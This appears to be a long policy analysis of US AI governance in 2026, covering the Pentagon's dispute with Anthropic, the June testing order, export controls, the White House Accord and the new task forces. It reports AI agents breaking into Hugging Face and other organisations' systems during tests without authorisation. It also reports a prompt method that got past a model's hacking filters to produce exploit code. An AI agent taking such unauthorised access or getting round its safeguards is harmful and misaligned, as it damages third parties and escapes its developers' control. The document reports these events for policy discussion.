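The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. New York's governor still signed a frontier safety law little more than a week after Trump issued the order. In March the White House sent Congress its framework for a national standard, which would override some state AI laws but keep others, including those on child protection and zoning. Like the moratorium, the framework could not take effect unless Congress passed it.

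### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The administration's conflict with Anthropic began over a contract. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its limits on how the military could use Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

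The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that kill without human supervision, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

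Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, held that the law and the chain of command should decide what the military does, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic had meant the exceptions as a concession, but Michael saw them as giving a company a say in the middle of an operation.

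On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Biden had used the same act to make developers report on their models, which House Republicans had called overreach.

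Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company. He mocked its "defective altruism", a play on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which much of the AI safety field grew. The formal designation followed on 3 March, justified in a four-page memo by Michael. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

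### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company sued in two courts.

In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a chance to respond first. The statute covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The company showed that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government produced no evidence against this. By then the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Their remaining argument was that the government could not trust Anthropic, partly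 because of what the company had told the press.

The court of appeals in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the statute concerns what a supplier does. In the majority's view, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse a task the Pentagon considered lawful. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the company met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

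On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, warning that the majority's reading would let the Pentagon blacklist almost any contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November, the court had not decided and the two sides had not settled. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

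So far the courts have let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work, including work that contractors do for it, but have rejected the wider punishment. That seems fair. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a military that depends on a model has to know the supplier won't restrict lawful uses. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it doesn't justify stopping a company that makes boots for the army from using Claude for its accounting.

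### A safety-minded developer as a political opponent

Neither disputed use is among the severe risks of frontier AI as Biden's order defined them, so the quarrel doesn't show whether the government cared about those risks. It may not have been mainly about safety either, because Hegseth wanted the same clause in every AI contract and any supplier that refused might have angered him.

Politics seems to have made the dispute worse. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium on state laws and supported California's frontier law, and in October 2025 Sacks had publicly accused it of scaring people to get regulations that suited it. In an internal memo that leaked on 4 March, Amodei blamed the company's treatment on its support for regulation and its failure to support Trump. He also dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal, announced hours after the break with Anthropic, as "safety theater".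 His explanation for the company's treatment is self-interested, but Trump's and Hegseth's own posts were about the company's ideology as much as its contract, and Lin relied on those posts in finding retaliation.

The punishment disrupted some of the government's own safety work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had worked with Anthropic to build the detector for dangerous nuclear questions, told its teams to pause work that used the company's models and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Lin's ruling does not mention whether the detector was affected.

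Developers also had a new reason to keep quiet about the dangers of their models. In November the America First Policy Institute urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the institute cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier models pose. No federal law requires companies to disclose such information, so the government relies on them to volunteer it, and they may volunteer less if they expect their warnings to be used against them in court.

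But the dispute did not divide people neatly by party. Dean Ball, who had hoped Republicans would do better on AI safety than Democrats, worked in the White House science office in 2025 and helped write the Action Plan. In March 2026 he signed a brief supporting Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, so did the libertarian Cato Institute, several technology trade associations and, in a personal capacity, employees of OpenAI and Google.

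The ban did not hold for long outside the Pentagon either. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos. Within weeks of Trump declaring that the government would never do business with the company again, Amodei was discussing the model with senior White House officials, and news outlets reported that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it.

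## Mythos and the June 2026 order on testing frontier models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model could find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and the company feared that attackers might use it against banks, hospitals and governments. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that would use the model for defence. Eight weeks after the announcement, Trump signed an order on testing such models before release. He had cancelled the signing of a very similar order in May.

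### What Mythos could do

Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, the institute noted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

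Mythos was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company, which ends with control of the whole network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts a month later, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The difference is weak evidence of improvement, because with only ten attempts each, two versions that both succeeded about half the time would differ by at least three successes in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. Stronger evidence is that the newer version also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before.

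The simulated networks had no defenders or security monitoring. The testers also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The results are therefore a poor guide to how Mythos would fare against a large bank with its own security team, but a better guide to the danger for a small hospital or a local water company.

### Who pressed for action

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned Wall Street leaders about Mythos at an urgent meeting in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that many of the bankers were already in town. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The British institute had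 not yet published its results, so Bessent and Powell must have relied on Anthropic's account or on private briefings. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk five weeks earlier.

The banks were worried about hacking because they could soon lose money to it, and they deal regularly with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. No industry of similar influence was asking for protection from engineered pathogens or from models that escape control. This probably helps explain why the eventual order covered only cyber capabilities.

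Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, worked on the response inside the White House. Anthropic also took part, and was suing the Pentagon throughout. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes about ten weeks of work with both men's offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies on the approach behind the order.

In early May The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a government review of new models before release. One option would have put the NSA, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence in charge, though not necessarily with the power to block a release, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). A White House official dismissed talk of an order as "speculation", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory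 government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). The same week Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden, jointly urged Congress to require outside audits of developers' safety claims. Buchanan was by then an adviser to Anthropic.

Hassett publicly compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. The comparison was misleading. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the agency approves it, but Görgen (2026) pointed out in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the draft leaked later in May was voluntary and gave the testing to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian regulator.

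### The signing that Trump cancelled

The draft asked developers to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 90 days before public release. Some companies wanted to cut this to 14 days, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the order. The intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department each wanted to control the testing. The plan to give the Treasury a leading role surprised people who expected CISA and NIST to do this work.

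Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May, and some chief executives were already on their way to Washington. Cairncross, Kratsios and the staff secretary, Will Scharf, had briefed David Sacks earlier that week, although he had left his White House job. Sacks told them he could live with the order but wanted a shorter window. He began raising objections late on Wednesday and telephoned Trump on Thursday morning, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the US was leading China and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", as Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*.

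The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied Trump before he cancelled, according to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*. Musk called this false, writing that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*. The evidence for Sacks's role is stronger because Politico also heard about it from a senior White House official.

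On his podcast that month, Sacks accepted that concerns about Mythos were legitimate and that the country needed defences. But he thought that "doomers" were using Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy, and that approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and its competitors were already keeping such models from the public. That was a fair description of how companies had behaved so far, but his approach left the decision to each company, and a competitor could decide differently.

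Sacks, who held no government post, had stopped in one morning an order that officials had worked on for weeks, but the delay lasted only twelve days. Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found just two notable changes. The revised order cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30 and formally placed the commerce secretary above the director of NIST in the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who had been JD Vance's counsel, concluded that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

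Even the cut from 90 days to 30 may matter less than it appears. Some news reports, including *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), describe the 30 days as coming before release to the general public. The order counts them back from release to "other trusted partners", which can happen much earlier. Glasswing partners received Mythos 63 days before Anthropic released Fable 5, its first public model of the same class. On that timetable the government would begin testing well ahead of the public:

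30 days + 63 days = 93 days

A developer that released a model to everyone at once would give the government much less time.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mainly with defending computer systems and testing the models that could attack them.

The order gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening the defences of military, intelligence and civilian systems. CISA was to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and help smaller organisations, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain security tools. Where appropriate, those tools could include covered frontier models, which can find flaws for defenders to fix as well as for attackers to exploit.

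The vulnerability clearinghouse is meant to help get software flaws fixed, since a model like Mythos may find them faster than software companies can patch them. Trump told the Treasury to set it up with the NSA and CISA, in voluntary cooperation with AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure. Its members would coordinate their searches, check that reported flaws were real, and decide which patches to distribute first.

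For testing, the order gave agencies 60 days to set up a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks of what models can do in cyberattacks, and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser and the director of CISA.
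4. If the model qualifies, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days, under rules that protect confidential information and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who receive the model next.

The section on testing ends with a clause that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It includes no procedure to follow if government testers find something alarming. In May, before the draft leaked, Hatheway had argued that reviewing models without consequences would not be meaningful oversight, and the final text did not address her objection. The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could also miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

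The order also directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which was already a crime. Görgen thought the order was lopsided because users faced prosecution while the companies that built the models could choose whether to cooperate.

The most detailed criticism was that the NSA both sets the classified standard and applies it. In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would do more to correct technical mistakes than institutional bias, because the centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

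The federation also wanted NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access lets a company repair its systems before attackers can use a similar model, but the order sets no public criteria for which banks or utilities receive that access.

### How it differs from Biden's order

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks in the definition | Weapons, hacking and loss of control | Hacking |
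| Test for which models count | Computation used in training, as a temporary stand-in | Performance on classified cyber benchmarks |
| Duty on developers | Report on training, security and test results | None |
| What the government receives | Information about the model | The model itself, if the developer agrees |
| Legal basis for the main provision | Defense Production Act | Voluntary cooperation |
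| What outsiders can read | The threshold and the list of required information | The outline of the process, but not the benchmarks |

Biden's order was broader and had more legal force. Developers above the threshold had to report. Trump's order covers one of the three severe risks and doesn't contain the word "safety".

Trump's order improves on Biden's in one respect. Government staff with access to a model can run their own tests, whereas a report covers only the tests the developer chose to run. Under Biden, the government got such access only through the AI Safety Institute's separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

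Measuring capability also avoids Sara Hooker's objection that training computation is an unreliable guide to risk. But a developer can calculate training computation in advance, whereas it has to ask the government how a model will score on a secret test.

The older order was clearly more transparent, though less open than it might seem. Anyone could read the threshold and comment on the reporting rule that Commerce proposed, but companies sent their reports to the government, not the public. Classifying the benchmarks is reasonable because publishing them would show attackers which techniques worried the NSA and let developers train their models to pass.

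### Could a later administration make it compulsory?

Sacks told Trump that even if Trump's administration reviewed models lightly, a later one could weaponize the system, and he cited Biden's stricter rules as a warning. He and his allies also argued that companies would feel obliged to take part from the start because they would fear what might happen if they refused. Officials answered that Trump's order would not bind a future administration anyway. They also rejected Sacks's claim that reviews would delay small updates to existing models.

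The officials were right about the law. A president who wants compulsory testing in 2029 can write a new order, but will need a statute to back it, either a new one or an existing one such as the Defense Production Act. Trump's order does not provide that authority, so Sacks could not have removed it by stopping the order.

Sacks had a stronger case about practical obstacles. If the system is still running in 2029, the NSA will have a tested set of benchmarks and developers will have routines for handing over their models, so making participation compulsory would require setting up much less. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill of November 2026, which would make the order's review mandatory, shows how easily legislators can build on the order. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) had advised clients in June that the framework could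 become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

Whether that counts against the order depends on one's view of compulsory testing. Sacks assumed it would slow American companies and help China. Someone who expects voluntary testing to fail as competition increases could accept his prediction and welcome the order because of it. Neither side stressed the possibility that a voluntary scheme that works fairly well may weaken the case for a law, and that the next president could then let the scheme lapse.

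The government is also a large customer, which makes it harder for companies to refuse the review. TechTarget noted that it was unclear how voluntary the review would be for companies that sell to federal agencies or are bidding for contracts. Those companies had recently seen the administration cut off Anthropic over a contract dispute.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Compulsion arrived ten days after Trump signed the order, from his own Commerce Department.

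Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, which Anthropic offered to the public, has filters that block most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer filters and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the US or worked for the company. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

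The government therefore caused the suspension, although it had not ordered the company to cut off Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of export controls of this kind in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

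The letter did not explain the danger in detail. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) gives a more alarming account, in which the method unlocked Mythos 5 and raised White House fears about access from China. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, while the government gave no public evidence for its view.

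In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported giving the government the power to stop a release, as long as a statute set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It complained that this directive met none of those conditions, and that no developer could release a new model if one narrow way around its filters were enough to force a recall.

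On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. These promises went well beyond what any developer was asked to do under the June order, and Anthropic made them while its most advanced products were unavailable or had only just returned.

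Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The June order's disclaimer, which had seemed to rule out such approval, applies only to the section on testing, and another clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under existing law. The government could therefore still use those powers to intervene in a company's models, even though the order itself did not create a licence.

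At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and first offered the model to partners the administration had approved, as Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The June order had described the choice of customers as a joint decision. Sacks had been right that companies would feel pressure to cooperate, but in June the pressure came chiefly from export controls, because the voluntary framework did not yet exist.

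### The framework that nobody outside can read

Trump's order set a 1 August deadline for the framework, and the White House finished it at about that time. Officials discussed it with leading technology companies at the White House on 4 August. The framework exempts lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download a copy and remove its safeguards.

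That exemption is hard to assess because its effect depends on how capable the exempt models are. A cheap open model with weak hacking skills would fall below the NSA's threshold anyway, so the exemption would spare its developer little more than having to ask. The exemption matters much more if a cheap open model is very capable, because nobody can recall the weights after publication. The government could switch off Fable 5 with a letter, but that would not have worked on a model that thousands of people had already copied.

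The White House had not published the framework when CBS News reported on it in September. The reasons for keeping benchmarks secret don't apply to the rules for using them. Unless those rules are published, outsiders can't tell what the government does after an alarming result, or whether it treats all developers alike. A new administration could also change the rules in 2029 without the public knowing what changed.

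## The agent incidents, the White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the summer of 2026, while the White House was working on its framework for testing models, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that uses software to carry out a task with little supervision. Neither company had authorised the break-ins, which gave officials real examples of a risk that had mostly been a prediction. By early October Trump had signed a voluntary agreement with six companies and set up a task force, but had imposed no new rules on developers.

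### The incidents of summer 2026

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. Axios reported that Josh Hawley, who had already proposed mandatory federal testing, opened a Senate inquiry into OpenAI in September.

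On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations since April, during tests the company had set up incorrectly. One of the models was Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using in June, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported. The breaches led to calls in Washington and Silicon Valley for new safeguards, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

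Agents also reached the government's own websites. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed federal sites during the summer, and it paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to the probing, while the Press Trust of India attributed it to a separate incident on 20 September. According to MeriTalk (2026), The New York Times reported in October that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The applications did far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, but they affected a federal department. Stan (2026) noted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they became the first case for Trump's new task force.

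### Companies ask for rules and Trump refuses

In May, David Sacks persuaded Trump that testing could slow American companies down, but by September some of those companies were asking for rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September. Three days later, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

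The companies had selfish reasons to say this, because OpenAI and Anthropic were among the leaders and a slowdown that applied to everyone would preserve their position. But Anthropic's draft bill, which it took to Congress in the autumn, could hurt the company badly. It would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control, The Business Times reported.

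Trump rejected the calls for regulation. In mid-September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In another post that month, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry. He added that the government would be "looking for BAD" and could do so under existing criminal and civil law. On 26 September he said the country was not going to put on the brakes.

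The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers under existing law. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can demand documents from companies and sue them over unfair or deceptive practices, but it can't require developers to get approval before they release a model.

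### An AI channel with China

Trump's main reason for not slowing down was China. Yet on 25 September, after his summit with Xi Jinping, his administration announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology. The Americans called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In a statement the next day, China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Reuters reported. The next exchange was due by November.

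Such a channel might be useful in incidents like the summer's. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank during a test, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the agreement does not limit what either country may build, so it provides no evidence on whether China would slow down if the US did.

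The two governments still regulate AI very differently at home. Beijing exercises central control over AI companies and content, while Washington relies on voluntary commitments and existing powers, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. In October China's leaders issued guidelines calling for AI risk warnings, emergency plans and faster adoption by industry. The guidelines aren't binding until Chinese agencies write detailed rules. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, listed dialogue with China among the priorities for Trump's new task force, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

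### What the companies promised

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Musk for xAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed Biden's 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments almost in full. Each company promised to:

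1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
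4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The outside audit is the most substantial of these promises, but it has large gaps. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own. Another gap is that the auditor assesses the company's controls, not its models. An auditor could find that a monitoring system works as designed without learning whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

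Board committees will also vary in independence. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so directors who seriously displeased him would struggle to keep their seats.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This could cause them legal trouble, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), because plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Competitors can usually agree on safety standards, but an agreement to hold back products looks much more like a cartel. Trump's signature does not exempt the companies from antitrust law.

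The Accord seems to carry no legal force, as El Cronista observed. Trump called it "morally binding" and a form of self-policing. Signatories that ignore it could still face legal trouble, because the FTC has long treated broken public promises, such as those in privacy policies, as deception. For example, the FTC could sue a company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor. But a company that openly withdrew from the Accord would probably face only bad publicity.

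### How the Accord compares with Biden's commitments

| Subject | Commitments to Biden, 2023 | Accord with Trump, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | In the July version, mainly new models beyond the industry frontier | The companies' models, with no threshold |
| Main check | Attack new models before release to find dangerous abilities | Monitor models during training and deployment |
| Risks named | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; control of physical systems; self-copying | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; models that enter systems in unintended ways |
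| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts join the testing | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| Responsibility inside the company | No particular team or committee | An internal team and a board committee |
| Information for the government | Share what they learn about dangerous capabilities | No promise |
| Information for the public | Publish reports on models' abilities and limits | No promise |
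| Model weights | Guard unreleased weights | No promise |
| Wider subjects | Watermarks, research on social harms, uses such as cancer research | None |
| Link to legislation | Keep the pledges until rules on the same issues take effect | Law "may make sense" later |

The Accord is better suited to the incidents of 2026 than Biden's commitments were. A promise to test a model before release does little about what the model does during the test, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time. The Accord covers training as well as deployment, and it applies to existing models. Unlike Biden's commitments, it also makes specific people at each company responsible.

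But Biden's commitments did far more to keep people outside the company informed. Under the Accord, the auditor reports its findings to the board, so a company could keep all four promises while the government and the public learned nothing about a dangerous model.

The two administrations also had different plans for what would follow. The September 2023 fact sheet, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, described an administration that "moves urgently on regulatory action", and Biden signed his executive order seven weeks later. Trump and the companies wrote only that it "may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring thought the White House had apparently gone "in the other direction" from its own June order on testing models before release. That is a little harsh, because the June order was also voluntary for developers, and the Accord did not replace it.

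### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump promised a task force in September and announced it on social media on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term, chairs it. One of his three vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whose FTC was investigating several of the companies that had just signed the Accord. Another is Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was previously managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against AI regulation. The third is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk. JD Vance and Pete Hegseth are also members, Hindustan Times reported, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

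The Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained the charter before the White House released any details, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. The subjects for Clayton's group include biosecurity, the water supply, banking, energy, transport and farming. The group has 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The report may also recommend changes to the law, including a requirement that AI companies tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their models' safeguards.

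The group adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), that started the 120 days, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the group commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last is an important addition because Trump's June order covered only hacking.

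The group also plans a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton and his vice chairs told companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated.

According to Stan, Michael will build the reporting system. He is an awkward choice because in October Anthropic was still fighting the designation that his memo had justified. Aviation regulators get pilots to report their mistakes partly by promising not to punish most who do. A developer that expects Michael to use its reports against it has a reason to report no more than the law requires.

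Trump's announcement gave the task force no role in enforcing the companies' promises, so it was unclear at first whether it would be involved in the Accord. After the first meeting, Clayton told CNBC that the group had set out "a protocol and path" for carrying out the promises, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, now run a working group on the Accord.

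Clayton's model is finance, where the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked with the industry to develop ways of measuring risk. Daws reported that Clayton might let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation, which would write and enforce the industry's own standards. American stockbrokers have one, but the law requires them to belong to it, and the SEC can reject its rules. In 2004, the SEC began a voluntary programme to supervise the largest investment banks. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in September 2008, after Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed, and concluded that voluntary regulation did not work.

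### The Justice Department joins in

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, who report to Attorney General Todd Blanche, lead it, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). They coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases on AI, recommend which to pursue first, and liaise with Clayton's group. They will also write guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge whether a company's compliance measures are good enough.

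The department wants to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use it for fraud or other crimes. These are all cases of people misusing AI. An agent that breaks into a company during a test doesn't fit this category well, because the main federal hacking statute applies to intentional access and the developer did not intend the break-in.

The new task force also absorbed the unit that the department had created in January to challenge state AI laws, as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains. The same officials will coordinate federal enforcement and sue states over their rules. Some of those rules could help the Accord work. In October, for example, California created a process for validating AI auditors, and the Accord has no such process.

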